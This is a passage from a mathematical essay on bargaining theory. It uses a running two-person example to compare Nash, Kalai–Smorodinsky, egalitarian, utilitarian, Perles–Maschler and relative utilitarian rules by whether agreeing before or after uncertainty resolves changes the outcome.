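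Armstrong's result is weaker than Myerson's because it covers one lottery at a time. Suppose Xenia and Yuri always bargain before the toss and use the Nash rule. With a 90 per cent chance of $A$, they choose expected utilities of (4.95, 9.9), which requires $r = 2$. With a 90 per cent chance of $B$, they choose (9.9, 4.95), which requires $r = 1/2$. Each plan is Pareto optimal and maximises a weighted sum, but no single value of $r$ works for both. Myerson's linearity condition applies to all lotteries at once, and the compactness step then yields one list of weights for all of them. We could reach the same conclusion from Armstrong's starting point by requiring a rule's separate choices to form a Pareto optimal policy before every possible lottery.

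Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* raised this point about varying weights. Another commenter accepted it but argued that the weights are still useful to people who want to delegate, since their agent would need to know only the weighted sum. One of the critics answered that if people must first apply the Nash rule to find the weights, they have already made their decision, and maximising the weighted sum only repeats it. The critic is right about the lottery that Xenia and Yuri had in mind when they set the weights, because their plan already covers every case. The agent would learn something new from the weights only if it later faced a different range of problems, and Xenia and Yuri may then no longer endorse the old ratio.

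The commenters also persuaded the post's author that the result depends on beliefs. A policy that looks Pareto optimal today might not have looked so yesterday, when people assigned different probabilities, so it is unclear which moment counts as "before" the uncertainty resolves. A linear rule with fixed weights avoids this problem because it makes the same choice from $A$ at every stage.

Xenia and Yuri would still have to agree on those weights, and each would want their own units to count for more. If they bargain over $r$ before they know which problems they will face, they need a rule for that first bargain. It cannot be the utilitarian rule, because they have not yet chosen its weights.

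## When agreeing early hurts no one: Myerson's second theorem

Under the egalitarian rule, Xenia and Yuri each lost 3 units by waiting for the toss between $A$ and $B$. The loss is wasteful, but neither has a motive to delay, because both do better by signing early. A rule causes more trouble if one of them expects to gain from waiting, because either can delay the agreement alone by refusing to sign.

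Myerson's second theorem is about rules that never create this conflict. A social choice function $F$ is concave if

$$F(\lambda S + (1-\lambda)T) \ge \lambda F(S) + (1-\lambda)F(T)$$

for all feasible sets and all probabilities, where the inequality has to hold for each person separately. This is the linearity condition with an inequality in place of the equation, so early agreement may be better than waiting, provided that nobody loses by it.

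This removes the motive to stall only if everyone assigns the same odds. If Yuri were sure that $B$ was coming, he would value the early egalitarian plan at 0, because it gives Xenia everything in $B$, and he would value waiting at 6. He would refuse to sign even though the rule is concave.

### An even chance of S or R

The toss between $A$ and $B$ does not reveal which rules violate concavity, since all four rules gave both people at least as much early as late. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides between $S$ ($x + 4y \le 8$), where Xenia has much more to gain, and the square $R$ ($x \le 4$, $y \le 4$). The averaged set contains the non-negative points with

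$$x \le 6, \qquad y \le 3, \qquad x + 4y \le 14.$$

| Rule | If $S$ comes up | If $R$ comes up | Average from waiting | Agreeing early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (1.6, 1.6) | (4, 4) | (2.8, 2.8) | (2.8, 2.8) |
| Proportional, four to one | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (6, 1.5) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | (8, 0) | (4, 4) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Nash | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 2.5) | (6, 2) |
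| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 2.5) | (4.67, 2.33) |

Under the Nash rule, Yuri expects 2 units if they agree early and 2.5 if they wait, so he would stall. The early plan gives him 4 units in $R$ and nothing in $S$. The Nash rule maximises a product, and a further unit adds less to the product when it goes to the person who already has more for their position. Yuri's good prospects in $R$ therefore reduce what he gets in $S$. If they wait and $S$ comes up, the rule applies to $S$ alone and gives him 1 unit. Yuri can also gain by waiting when the odds are uneven. If $S$ has an 80 per cent chance, the Nash rule gives (5.2, 1.3) early and an average of (4, 1.6) late.

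Xenia cannot get Yuri to sign early by offering him more, because the point (4, 2.5) already lies on the edge $x + 4y = 14$. Any early agreement that gave him more than 2.5 would give her less than 4. Under the Nash rule, waiting wastes no utility here, unlike in the toss between $A$ and $B$, where an early deal could have shared out what waiting wasted. The two people just have opposite interests in when to agree.

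### What the theorem leaves

Myerson proved that if a social choice function is concave, Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

"Egalitarian" here covers more than equal gains. Each starting point $z$ and list of positive numbers $p$ defines a rule that chooses the highest feasible point on the line $z + tp$. If the rule chooses $z + sp$ from $S$ and $z + tp$ from $T$, the average of these points is feasible in the averaged set and lies on the same line. Its choice from the averaged set is therefore at least as good for everyone as that average, so the rule is concave. It is also weakly Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives. The theorem would therefore be false unless "egalitarian" covered all these rules, including the four-to-one rule in the table.

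Myerson's model has no baseline, so the starting point is part of the rule and need not be (0, 0). For example, a rule also qualifies if it gives both people as much as possible while always giving Xenia 3 units more than Yuri. Kalai's proportional rules instead start from the baseline given in each problem.

This theorem must assume only weak Pareto optimality, because an egalitarian rule can leave gains unused when the feasible set is a box. Under strong Pareto optimality, only utilitarian rules remain, as the proof below shows. Rachmilevitch's result about negotiating in stages also depended on the choice between these two conditions.

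### A proof for two people

A proof for two people can start by defining the box under a point as the set of all points at or below it. Let $P$ be the set of points that the rule picks from their own boxes.

The rule's choice from any feasible set $S$ belongs to $P$ because the box under $F(S)$ lies inside $S$, so by independence the rule also picks $F(S)$ from that box. $P$ is also convex. If $a$ and $b$ belong to $P$, a lottery over their boxes averages to the box under a point between $a$ and $b$. By concavity, the rule gives both people at least what that point gives them, and the box contains nothing better, so the rule picks that point.

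Suppose first that $P$ is a line. Both people's utilities must rise together along it, since otherwise it would miss some sufficiently low boxes. The choice from every set lies on this line, so by weak Pareto optimality it is the highest feasible point on the line. The rule is therefore egalitarian in the wide sense.

Suppose that $P$ is the whole plane, so that the rule picks the top corner of every box. Then every choice is strongly Pareto optimal. If $S$ contained a point $s$ that gave Yuri more than $F(S)$ and Xenia no less, independence would require the rule to pick $F(S)$ from the box under $s$, but the rule picks $s$, the top corner of that box.

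The next step uses a lottery that yields $S$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise yields the box under some point $a$. The averaged set is a smaller copy of $S$ in a new position. Concavity guarantees everyone at least their utility at $\lambda F(S) + (1-\lambda)a$. This point is strongly Pareto optimal in the copy, so the rule must pick it. The rule therefore makes corresponding choices from sets that differ only in size and position.

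If a set's efficient edge is a single sloping segment, the rule always picks one end of it, either Xenia's or Yuri's. If it picked a point partway along, we could cut a short piece off one end. Independence would keep the choice where it was, but the rule must also go the same fraction of the way along the shortened segment, which is a different point.

Which end the rule picks depends only on the slope $m$, the utility Yuri loses for each unit Xenia gains. If the rule picks Xenia's end at one slope, it also picks her end at every shallower slope. To see why, suppose it picked Yuri's end of a shallow segment and Xenia's end of a steep one, and take an even lottery over the two sets. The edge of the averaged set consists of a shallow stretch followed by a steep one. By independence, the choice from this edge must also be the choice from whichever stretch contains it, so it can only be one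 of the two far ends. Concavity rules out both, because Xenia would get less at Yuri's far end than she expects from waiting, and Yuri would get less at Xenia's far end than he expects.

A threshold rate $r$ therefore separates the two cases. For any other point $s$ of a feasible set $S$, we can shrink $S$ to the segment between $F(S)$ and $s$, and by independence the rule still picks $F(S)$. So $rx + y$ is at least as large at $F(S)$ as at $s$, and the rule is utilitarian. If $r$ is zero or infinite, one person has all the weight.

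The remaining possibility is that $P$ is wider than a line but leaves out part of the plane. For example, a rule might maximise the total while never letting the two people's utilities differ by more than 3. It picks (4, 1) from $S$ and (4, 4) from $R$, an average of (4, 2.5). From the averaged set it picks (5.2, 2.2), so Yuri would stall to get 2.5 on average instead of 2.2. Because the outcome in $R$ is equal, the rule can allow more inequality in $S$ when it considers both together. A full proof has to check the other possible shapes of $P$. Among those, the only rules under which agreeing early hurts no one give one person all the weight and limit what the other can receive as a by-product.

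### Compromises, floors and ties

The theorem rules out compromises between the two families. Kıbrıs mentions the generalised Gini rules, which the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson introduced as mixtures of the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. One such rule maximises a weighted sum in which the worse-off person's utility counts three times as much as the other's. It picks (8, 0) from $S$, where Xenia must give up a lot for Yuri to gain a little, and (6, 6) from $A$. With an even chance of each, waiting gives an average of (7, 3). Agreeing early gives about (5.67, 5.67), so now Xenia would stall. The rule is independent and weakly Pareto optimal, but it fails because the weights depend on who is worse off, and averaging the two sets can change who that is or remove the difference.

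Individual rationality made the utilitarian rule's outcome depend on timing, and it can also give a party a reason to stall. If Yuri could always secure 1 unit alone, the individually rational utilitarian rule would give (6, 2) before the toss between $S$ and $R$ and an average of (4, 2.5) after it. Yuri would therefore gain by waiting, just as under the Nash rule, which gives the same numbers. To keep such a floor and prevent stalling, one would have to guarantee it in each outcome separately, whenever the parties sign.

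Ties are awkward for the utilitarian side. Let $C$ again be the triangle $x + y \le 10$, from which an even-handed rule with equal weights would pick (5, 5). Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of $C$ and a 20 per cent chance that Xenia can get nothing and Yuri can get up to 10. The averaged set is $C$ with the extra limit $x \le 8$. Concavity requires at least

$$0.8\,(5, 5) + 0.2\,(0, 10) = (4, 6),$$

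which is on the edge, so it must be the choice. But (5, 5) is still available in this smaller set, and independence requires the rule to pick that instead.

A utilitarian rule can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions only if it breaks ties like this one by choosing an end of the edge, for example by always giving Xenia all 10 units. Strictly speaking, adding symmetry to the conditions therefore excludes every utilitarian rule and leaves only equal gains. This is a weak argument for egalitarianism, because a utilitarian who is indifferent between (4, 6) and (5, 5) can use a rule that selects all the tied points, or choose the midpoint and give up independence in ties. The linear rules that Bachi and Rachmilevitch describe do the latter when they pick midpoints.

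Without an efficiency condition, a rule that always stays at (0, 0) would pass, because delay cannot matter to people who never gain anything. Dropping independence allows a more interesting possibility.

### A rule that needs no common scale

Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, observe that the points of a feasible set often represent expectations about uncertain events. The set then changes as the uncertainties resolve, and bargainers without a fixed deadline have to consider delay. Bargainers who follow their two-person rule always prefer to agree immediately.

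Their main axiom is superadditivity. If $S + T$ is the combined feasible set of two projects that the parties will both carry out, the rule must satisfy

$$F(S + T) \ge F(S) + F(T).$$

Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2017) proved that superadditivity and concavity are equivalent for Pareto optimal rules, with any number of people. To see why concavity implies superadditivity, suppose there is an even chance of $S$ and of a set that offers only the baseline (0, 0). The averaged set is a half-size copy of $S$. Concavity guarantees everyone at least their share of half of $F(S)$. Since half of $F(S)$ is efficient in the copy, the rule must choose exactly that point. The choice therefore scales with the size of the set. Since $S + T$ is twice the even average of $S$ and $T$, the choice from the sum is twice the choice from the average. By concavity, this is at least $F(S) + F(T)$.

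To apply the Perles–Maschler rule, imagine two points on the efficient edge, one starting at Xenia's best outcome and the other at Yuri's. They move towards each other in small steps. In each pair of steps, the product of one person's loss and the other's gain is the same for both points, and the rule picks the place where they meet. On a straight stretch of edge where Xenia's utility changes by $\Delta x$ and Yuri's by $\Delta y$, the number of steps is proportional to

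$$\sqrt{|\Delta x\,\Delta y|}.$$

The meeting point is halfway along the edge by this measure of length, under which horizontal and vertical stretches have length zero. On a triangle, the meeting point is the midpoint of the edge, so the rule agrees with Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky on $S$ and $A$.

In the toss between $S$ and $R$, the sloping part of the averaged set runs from (2, 3) to (6, 2). Its midpoint is (4, 2.5), which is what Xenia and Yuri expect from waiting, so Yuri no longer has a reason to stall. With an even chance of $S$ and $A$, the edge runs from (0, 10) to (4, 9) and then to (8.5, 0). The two stretches have lengths of 2 and about 6.36. The point halfway along the edge is (5.54, 5.91), which both people prefer to the (4.25, 5) they expect from waiting.

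The rule is also scale invariant. Multiplying Yuri's utility by 4 doubles the length of every stretch, so the halfway point doesn't move. Of the rules considered earlier, only dictatorships were both scale invariant and concave.

The Perles–Maschler rule gives up independence, and the violations can be large. When the limit $y \le 9$ cuts off the top of $A$, the rule's choice moves from (4.5, 9) to (6.75, 4.5). Yuri loses half his utility because options that would have given him more than 9 were removed. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, he lost only 3 units in the same case. Kıbrıs adds that the Perles–Maschler rule violates a mild monotonicity condition, under which nobody should lose when the set expands but everyone's best hope stays the same. From the overlap of $A$ and $B$, the rule picks (6, 6). If the set expands to include all of $A$ with $y \le 9$, both people's best hopes stay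 at 9 and every new point gives Yuri more than 6 and Xenia less than 6, yet Yuri's utility falls to 4.5.

The approach fails with three people. In *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982), Perles showed that the axioms contradict each other even in unanimity games, where any one person's refusal leaves everyone at the baseline. A serial dictatorship, which maximises the first person's utility, then the second's and so on, is efficient, scale invariant and superadditive for any number of people, so the contradiction depends on the remaining axioms, such as equal treatment. *Extension of the Perles-Maschler Solution to N-Person Bargaining Games* (Calvo Ramón and Gutierrez, 1994) offers a method for larger groups, in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule governs movement along a path of intermediate agreements. By Perles's result, such an extension must give up at least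 one of the original axioms. Thomson remarks in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that the Perles–Maschler rule has played no role in the recent literature.

### When the fallback is uncertain

People may know what they can achieve together and not know what will happen if they fail. A firm and a union, for example, may be waiting for a court to decide what happens to wages without a contract. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, study this situation. Their counterpart to concavity keeps the feasible set $S$ fixed and averages two possible baselines $d$ and $e$:

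$$F(S, \lambda d + (1-\lambda)e) \ge \lambda F(S, d) + (1-\lambda)F(S, e).$$

Again, nobody should lose by agreeing before the uncertainty resolves. An early agreement replaces the fallback altogether, so only the fallback's expected value matters to people who agree early.

Take the overlap of $A$ and $B$, where $2x + y \le 18$ and $x + 2y \le 18$. Xenia's fallback is 0, and Yuri's will be 0 or 5 with equal probability. If they agree early, they bargain from their expected fallbacks, (0, 2.5).

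| Rule | Yuri's fallback is 0 | Yuri's fallback is 5 | Average from waiting | Agreeing early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (2.67, 7.67) | (4.33, 6.83) | (4.33, 6.83) |
| Nash | (6, 6) | (4, 7) | (5, 6.5) | (6, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6, 6) | (3.59, 7.21) | (4.79, 6.60) | (4.86, 6.57) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |

Yuri would delay agreement under the Nash rule because the edge has a corner at (6, 6). A fallback of 2.5 leaves the Nash outcome at that corner, but a fallback of 5 moves it one unit in his favour, and waiting keeps his even chance of gaining that unit. He also gains slightly by waiting under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The plain utilitarian rule passes trivially because it ignores the baseline.

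The egalitarian rule passes in every convex set, for the same reason that it passed Myerson's test. People move in the same direction from either baseline, so the average of the two outcomes lies on the line that starts from the average baseline. This argument requires only that the direction not depend on the baseline. A rule could use equal gains in one feasible set and four-to-one gains in another and still pass, so uncertainty about the fallback alone does not imply Kalai's single fixed ratio. If the rule must also ignore options below the baseline, then two sets that are the same above some baseline must share a direction.

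The Nash rule meets narrower conditions. If its outcomes from all the relevant baselines lie on the same straight stretch of edge, averaging the baselines averages the outcomes exactly, and timing makes no difference. *Nash solution and timing of bargaining* (Chun 1988) and *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson 1990) examine the connection between the Nash rule and this kind of uncertainty. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) derives the Nash rules for any number of people without independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its main axiom requires that the outcome stay the same when the baseline moves to any point between the original baseline and the agreed outcome.

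In the example with a fallback of (0, 5), the Nash outcome is (4, 7). If the baseline moves halfway to that outcome, to (2, 6), the remaining gains are half as large but in the same ratio, and the Nash outcome is still (4, 7). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails this test. Moving the baseline halfway to its own outcome changes the ratio of the most each person could gain, which shifts the outcome from (3.59, 7.21) to (3.79, 7.10). The egalitarian rule also passes, so a characterisation of the Nash rule needs a further condition that the egalitarian rule violates, such as scale invariance.

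The egalitarian, Nash, lexicographic egalitarian and Kalai–Rosenthal rules, which Chun (2021) names as members of the "linear" family, all pass this halfway test. The Kalai–Rosenthal rule resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but it measures each person's best possible outcome over the whole feasible set, including points that leave someone else below the baseline. Those outcomes don't change when the baseline moves, so the rule's target stays the same. Further axioms select particular members of the family. Chun (1989) singled out the lexicographic egalitarian rule by requiring, roughly, that uncertainty about the baseline affect everyone in the same way.

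These conditions all average utilities, which requires probabilities. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (2002) replaces expected utility with the maximin criterion, under which people judge a prospect by its worst case. An efficiency condition based on this criterion leads to generalisations of the monotone path rules. A monotone path rule picks the highest feasible point on a fixed path along which everyone's utility rises. The egalitarian rule is the special case in which the path is a straight line with equal gains. In the proof of Myerson's theorem, the path had to be straight because averaging boxes forced the midpoint of any two points on the path to lie on it. The maximin criterion involves no averaging, so it gives no such reason for the path to be straight.

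## Timing consistency without comparing utilities: relative utilitarianism

Myerson's utilitarian rules need a fixed exchange rate between Xenia's units of utility and Yuri's. People who doubt that anyone can justify such a rate will want a scale-invariant rule, but scale invariance conflicts with linearity. A linear, Pareto optimal rule that picks (6, 8) from the curved set $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$ must use a rate of 3/4 in every problem. If we double all of Yuri's numbers, scale invariance requires the rule to pick (6, 16) from the stretched set. The edge there is twice as steep, so the rate must be 3/2. A fixed rate is compatible with scale invariance only if it is zero or infinite, which makes one person a dictator.

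The Perles–Maschler rule avoids this conflict by satisfying concavity instead of linearity, but it works for only two people. The relative utilitarian rule works for any number of people and keeps the linearity equation, though only for some pairs of problems. Let $a_i$ again be the most that person $i$ can get when no one falls below the baseline. The rule maximises

$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{a_1 - d_1} + \dots + \frac{u_n - d_n}{a_n - d_n}$$

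over the points at or above the baseline. Each term is the fraction of their best possible gain that a person receives.

On the square $R$ the rule picks (4, 4), like the others. On the triangle $S$ it maximises $x/8 + y/2$, which equals 1 everywhere on the sloping edge. The same thing happens in $A$, $B$ and every other triangle with its right angle at the baseline, so the rule counts all efficient outcomes there as equally good. Two sets whose edges bulge outwards are more informative:

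- $C$, with corners (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 3.5) and (4, 0)
- $D$, with corners (0, 0), (0, 4), (8, 3) and (20, 0)

From $C$ the relative utilitarian rule picks (3, 3.5), which gives Xenia 75 per cent of the most she could get and Yuri 87.5 per cent of the most he could get. From $D$ it picks (8, 3), which gives Xenia 40 per cent and Yuri 75 per cent.

### Linearity among problems with matching ranges

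Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, derived this rule by keeping three of Nash's four axioms (Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance) and replacing the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a condition he calls weak linearity. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, describes the result as an adaptation of Myerson's theorem to a scale-invariant setting and interprets weak linearity as dynamic consistency, which here means that early and late choices agree.

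Since full linearity conflicts with scale invariance, the condition can't apply to every pair of problems. It is enough to require

$$F(\lambda S + (1-\lambda)T) = \lambda F(S) + (1-\lambda)F(T) \quad \text{whenever } a(S) = a(T),$$

where both problems have the same baseline and each person has the same best hope in both.

We can derive the relative utilitarian rule from this by starting with problems that have a baseline of zero and in which everyone's best hope is 1. The average of two such problems is another one, so the argument for Myerson's theorem works within this class, and the rule must maximise the same weighted sum in all of them. Symmetry then makes the weights equal, as in Myerson's model. Scale invariance extends the result to every other problem, because we can rescale the problem until each person's best hope is 1, maximise the unweighted sum and convert the answer back.

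Nash's proof also combines rescaling with symmetry. He rescales the problem so that the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). The feasible set then lies on or below the line $x + y = 2$. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the rule picks (1, 1) from the triangle under that line, and by independence it must also pick (1, 1) from the smaller feasible set inside the triangle. Without independence, the choice from the triangle doesn't constrain the choice from the smaller set. Linearity connects sets differently, by forcing symmetric sets and all others with the same ranges to share one pair of weights.

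We can illustrate the difference by dividing Xenia's utility in $D$ by 5. This gives a set $D'$ with corners (0, 4), (1.6, 3) and (4, 0), apart from the baseline, and the most each person can get is now 4 in both $C$ and $D'$. With an even chance of $C$ and $D'$, the relative utilitarian rule gives (2.3, 3.25) whether they agree early or wait. The Nash rule gives about (2.45, 3.06) if they agree early and an average of (2.5, 3) if they wait, so Xenia would gain slightly by waiting.

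### What happens when the ranges differ

We now restore Xenia's original numbers in $D$ and choose between $C$ and $D$ by tossing a fair coin. Xenia can get at most 4 in one set and 20 in the other, and Yuri can get at most 4 in each. The outer edge of the averaged set has corners at (0, 4), (4, 3.5), (5.5, 3.25), (11.5, 1.75) and (12, 0).

| Rule | If $C$ comes up | If $D$ comes up | Average from waiting | Agreeing early |
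|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | (3, 3.5) | (8, 3) | (5.5, 3.25) | (11.5, 1.75) |
| Nash | (3, 3.5) | (10, 2.5) | (6.5, 3) | (9.25, 2.31) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (3.11, 3.11) | (11.11, 2.22) | (7.11, 2.67) | (7.93, 2.64) |
| Perles–Maschler | (3.17, 2.90) | (11.17, 2.21) | (7.17, 2.55) | (7.41, 2.77) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | (3, 3.5) | (20, 0) | (11.5, 1.75) | (11.5, 1.75) |

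Under the relative utilitarian rule, Yuri expects 3.25 if they wait and 1.75 if they agree early. He would refuse to sign early, so the rule violates concavity as well as linearity. In this example, timing also matters more under this rule than under Nash's, even though the relative utilitarian rule is the one Baris derives from a timing axiom.

The inconsistency comes from the normalisation. The rule divides each person's gain by their best hope, so one unit for Xenia counts as much as $a_2/a_1$ units for Yuri. That rate is 1 in $C$ and 1/5 in $D$. In the averaged set, Xenia's best hope is 12 and the rate is 1/3. On the lower stretch of $D$'s edge, from (8, 3) to (20, 0), each unit Xenia gains takes a quarter of a unit from Yuri. The rule therefore stops at (8, 3) when the rate is 1/5, but the early plan uses a rate of 1/3 and goes all the way to (20, 0). In $C$, the rule makes the same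 choice at a rate of 1/3 as at a rate of 1.

The odds therefore affect what happens in $D$. If $C$ has probability $p$, Xenia's overall best hope is $20 - 16p$ and the rate is $1/(5 - 4p)$, which exceeds 1/4 when $p$ exceeds 1/4. Early and late agreement give the same result when $p$ is below 1/4, but when $p$ is above 1/4, Yuri gets nothing in $D$ under early agreement because $C$ might have come up.

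Scale invariance has this effect because it treats each problem in isolation. Xenia ranks the lotteries within $D$ exactly as she ranks those within $D'$, so a scale-invariant rule must treat the two as one problem. But they are not interchangeable in a lottery with $C$, because the larger numbers in $D$ mean that she cares far more about how $D$ turns out than about how $C$ does. The rule's choice reflects this difference if it is applied before the toss, but not if it is applied after. The difference concerns only Xenia's own stakes in the two problems, so the conflict arises without anyone comparing her utility with Yuri's.

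Baris also reports that, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the relative utilitarian rule is ex ante efficient when we treat the bargaining problem as a lottery over future problems. This holds when the ranges match, since the same weights then support the choice in every set, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose we move the middle corner of $C$ from (3, 3.5) to (2, 3). The rule picks (2, 3) if this set comes up and (8, 3) if $D$ does. Before the toss, Xenia could offer to give up 1 unit in the altered set, which would give Yuri half a unit, if he gave up half a unit in $D$, which would give her 2. She would gain on average and he would lose nothing, so waiting until after the toss to choose is inefficient.

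The ranges need not be identical, because only the ratio between them affects the rate. If the coin decides between $C$ and a copy of $C$ twice the size, the rate is 1 throughout and timing doesn't matter. The relative utilitarian rule is therefore reasonable for people who face a series of disputes in which their stakes rise and fall together.

### Choosing a rule before knowing the problems

People might agree in advance to use a rule even when its outcomes depend on timing. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2009), Marcus Pivato imagines a person who expects to bargain many times without knowing what the problems will be or which position she will hold in them. She thinks, for example, that she is equally likely to be the employer or the worker. Her expected utility is then the average over the positions, which in a two-person problem is half the expected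 total. She therefore does best under the plain utilitarian rule, whatever probabilities she assigns to the problems.

Pivato then allows only scale-invariant rules. He describes each problem as a standard shape, in which everyone's highest possible utility is 1, and a stretching factor for each position. If the stretching factors are independent of the shape and have the same average for every position, the person's expected utility depends only on the expected total utility in the standard shapes. The relative utilitarian rule maximises the total in each shape, so it is the best scale-invariant rule for her. Everyone else who reasons this way reaches the same conclusion, even if they assign different probabilities.

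Pivato calls these conditions fairly restrictive, and the toss between $C$ and $D$ violates them. The average stretching factor is 12 for Xenia's position and 4 for Yuri's. Someone with an even chance of holding either position would expect 4.375 units from applying the relative utilitarian rule after the toss, but 6.625 from a plan that picks (3, 3.5) in $C$ and (20, 0) in $D$. Without the conditions, Pivato gets a generalised rule whose weights vary with the shape of the problem. The assumption of equal averages also partly serves as a common scale, because it amounts to claiming that the stakes are the same in every position in the long run.

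Pivato's result concerns when people choose the rule, but they still have to apply it after learning what each problem is. At that point somebody will usually prefer another rule. He concludes that people would have to commit irrevocably at the start, with heavy penalties for defection. Each would be willing to commit if everyone else had to as well.

In the same paper, Pivato also considers a neutral arbitrator who ranks bargaining rules. The arbitrator prefers rules that are better for everyone, ranks two rules the same way after each is mixed with the same third rule, and regards all dictatorships as equally good or bad. These assumptions imply that only the sum of people's shares matters. For example, suppose that in some problem one rule gives Xenia and Yuri shares of (1, 0.5) and another gives them (0.5, 1). An even lottery between the first outcome and a dictatorship by Yuri gives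 (0.5, 0.75), and so does an even lottery between the second outcome and a coin toss over who is dictator. The arbitrator is indifferent between the two dictatorial components, so the original outcomes must be equally good.

Pivato doubts that the bargainers would accept the premise about dictatorships, since people tend to find their own dictatorship less objectionable than anyone else's. The premise also shows that relative utilitarianism, instead of using a common scale, stipulates that moving from the baseline to the best outcome they can hope for is worth the same for everyone, however much they have at stake.

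### Lotteries that the parties choose

Peitler reaches the relative utilitarian rule without considering uncertainty about the feasible set. His requirement is that an arbitrator's choices fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice between lotteries. Under these axioms a lottery can't be better than every one of its possible prizes, nor worse than all of them. Peitler expresses this in two conditions on rules that may select several points at once:

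- No benefit of randomization: if a rule selects a point when lotteries are unavailable, it still selects that point when the parties may also use lotteries.
- Convexity: if a convex feasible set contains two selected points, the rule also selects every lottery between them.

In symbols, the first condition is $f(S) \subseteq f(\operatorname{conv} S)$, where $\operatorname{conv} S$ is the set $S$ with all lotteries added.

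The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules satisfy convexity trivially, because they pick a single point from any convex set, but they fail the other condition. To adapt Peitler's proof to the square $R$, suppose Xenia and Yuri can each get up to 4, but at least one of them must settle for 2 or less. Without lotteries, the Nash rule selects both (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, in the version for non-convex sets that Peitler uses, selects (2, 2). With lotteries, the feasible set expands to all points of $R$ with $x + y \le 6$, and both rules pick only (3, 3), selecting an even lottery between (4, 2) and (2, 4) over either outcome. From the same set, the relative utilitarian rule selects (4, 2), (2, 4) and every lottery between them.

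Peitler proves that the relative utilitarian rule is the only one that satisfies these two conditions together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry and a weak form of independence. His proof for two people starts with a set whose only efficient points are $(1, x)$ and $(x, 1)$. The rule selects both by symmetry. They remain selected when lotteries become available, and convexity adds the whole segment between them, on which the shares add up to $1 + x$. Any other set with best hopes of 1 and a largest total of $1 + x$ fits under this segment and touches it. Weak independence then requires the rule to select exactly the points where they touch, which are those with the largest total.

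Weak independence applies only if removing options leaves everyone's best hope unchanged. Full independence would contradict the other axioms, as $A$ illustrates. The relative utilitarian rule selects every point on $A$'s sloping edge, from (0, 18) to (9, 0). If the limit $y \le 9$ removes Yuri's best outcomes, full independence would require the rule to select all the remaining points on the edge. But the rule selects only (4.5, 9), because each unit of Yuri's utility is now a larger share of Yuri's best hope.

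This dependence on the feasible set explains how the rule can satisfy Peitler's conditions and still fail Myerson's. Peitler allows the arbitrator's preferences to vary between problems. In $C$, in $D$ and in their average, the arbitrator maximises a weighted sum and gains nothing by randomising, but the weights differ each time. Peitler's conditions apply to lotteries that the parties can choose within one problem, whereas Myerson's applies to a lottery over problems that nobody chooses. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that, even within a single problem, any bargaining rule that requires symmetry before a lottery resolves is inconsistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Many people consider such symmetry fair, but Peitler argues that the appeal of a coin toss is no reason to give up rationality.

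An arbitrator also needs to know people's utilities. Scale invariance prevents people from gaining by multiplying their numbers, but they may still misstate their preferences. Peitler designs a procedure for people who know one another's utilities and an arbitrator who doesn't. Each person proposes an outcome and states what share of their largest possible gain over the baseline it would give each member of the group. If all the proposals are identical, the outcome takes effect. If there are exactly two different proposals and their shares add up to different totals, people vote in turn on the one with the larger total. Anyone who rejects it gets their best outcome with a probability equal to the share claimed for them, and otherwise everyone gets the baseline. Somebody therefore has a reason to reject an inflated claim. In equilibrium the group reaches a relative utilitarian outcome, provided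 that at least one such outcome leaves everyone better off than disagreement.

### Giving up scale invariance again

Peitler obtains the plain utilitarian rule by dropping scale invariance and restoring full independence. Let $s$ be the largest total in some feasible set, and suppose an indivisible item is worth $s$ to each of two people. By symmetry, the rule selects both the outcome where the first person gets the item and the outcome where the second does. By the conditions on lotteries, it also selects every lottery between these outcomes. Those lotteries form the edge $x + y = s$. The original feasible set lies on or below this edge, so full independence requires the rule to select exactly the points of the set that are on the edge, which are those with the largest total.

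Peitler recommends this version when the units carry information, for example when they measure willingness to pay. If one person values an item at \$100 and another at \$50, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person. A scale-invariant rule must treat this case like one in which both value it at \$50, so the relative utilitarian rule is indifferent about who gets it.

Xenia and Yuri could try to combine the advantages of both rules by calculating a rate from their overall ranges before the toss and keeping it afterwards. For $C$ and $D$ the rate would be 1/3, so they would choose (3, 3.5) in $C$ and (20, 0) in $D$, whether they agreed early or late. But if $D$ came up, Yuri could object that the ranges in $D$ alone imply a rate of 1/5, which would entitle him to 3 units. To hold him to the plan, they would have to treat 1/3 as correct even in a problem whose own ranges imply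 another rate, and keep it when unforeseen problems arise. They would then have full timing consistency, but only because they had adopted a common scale. They could avoid needing one by recalculating the rate for each problem, but then one of them may gain by waiting.

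## Whether fairness should be judged before or after luck plays out

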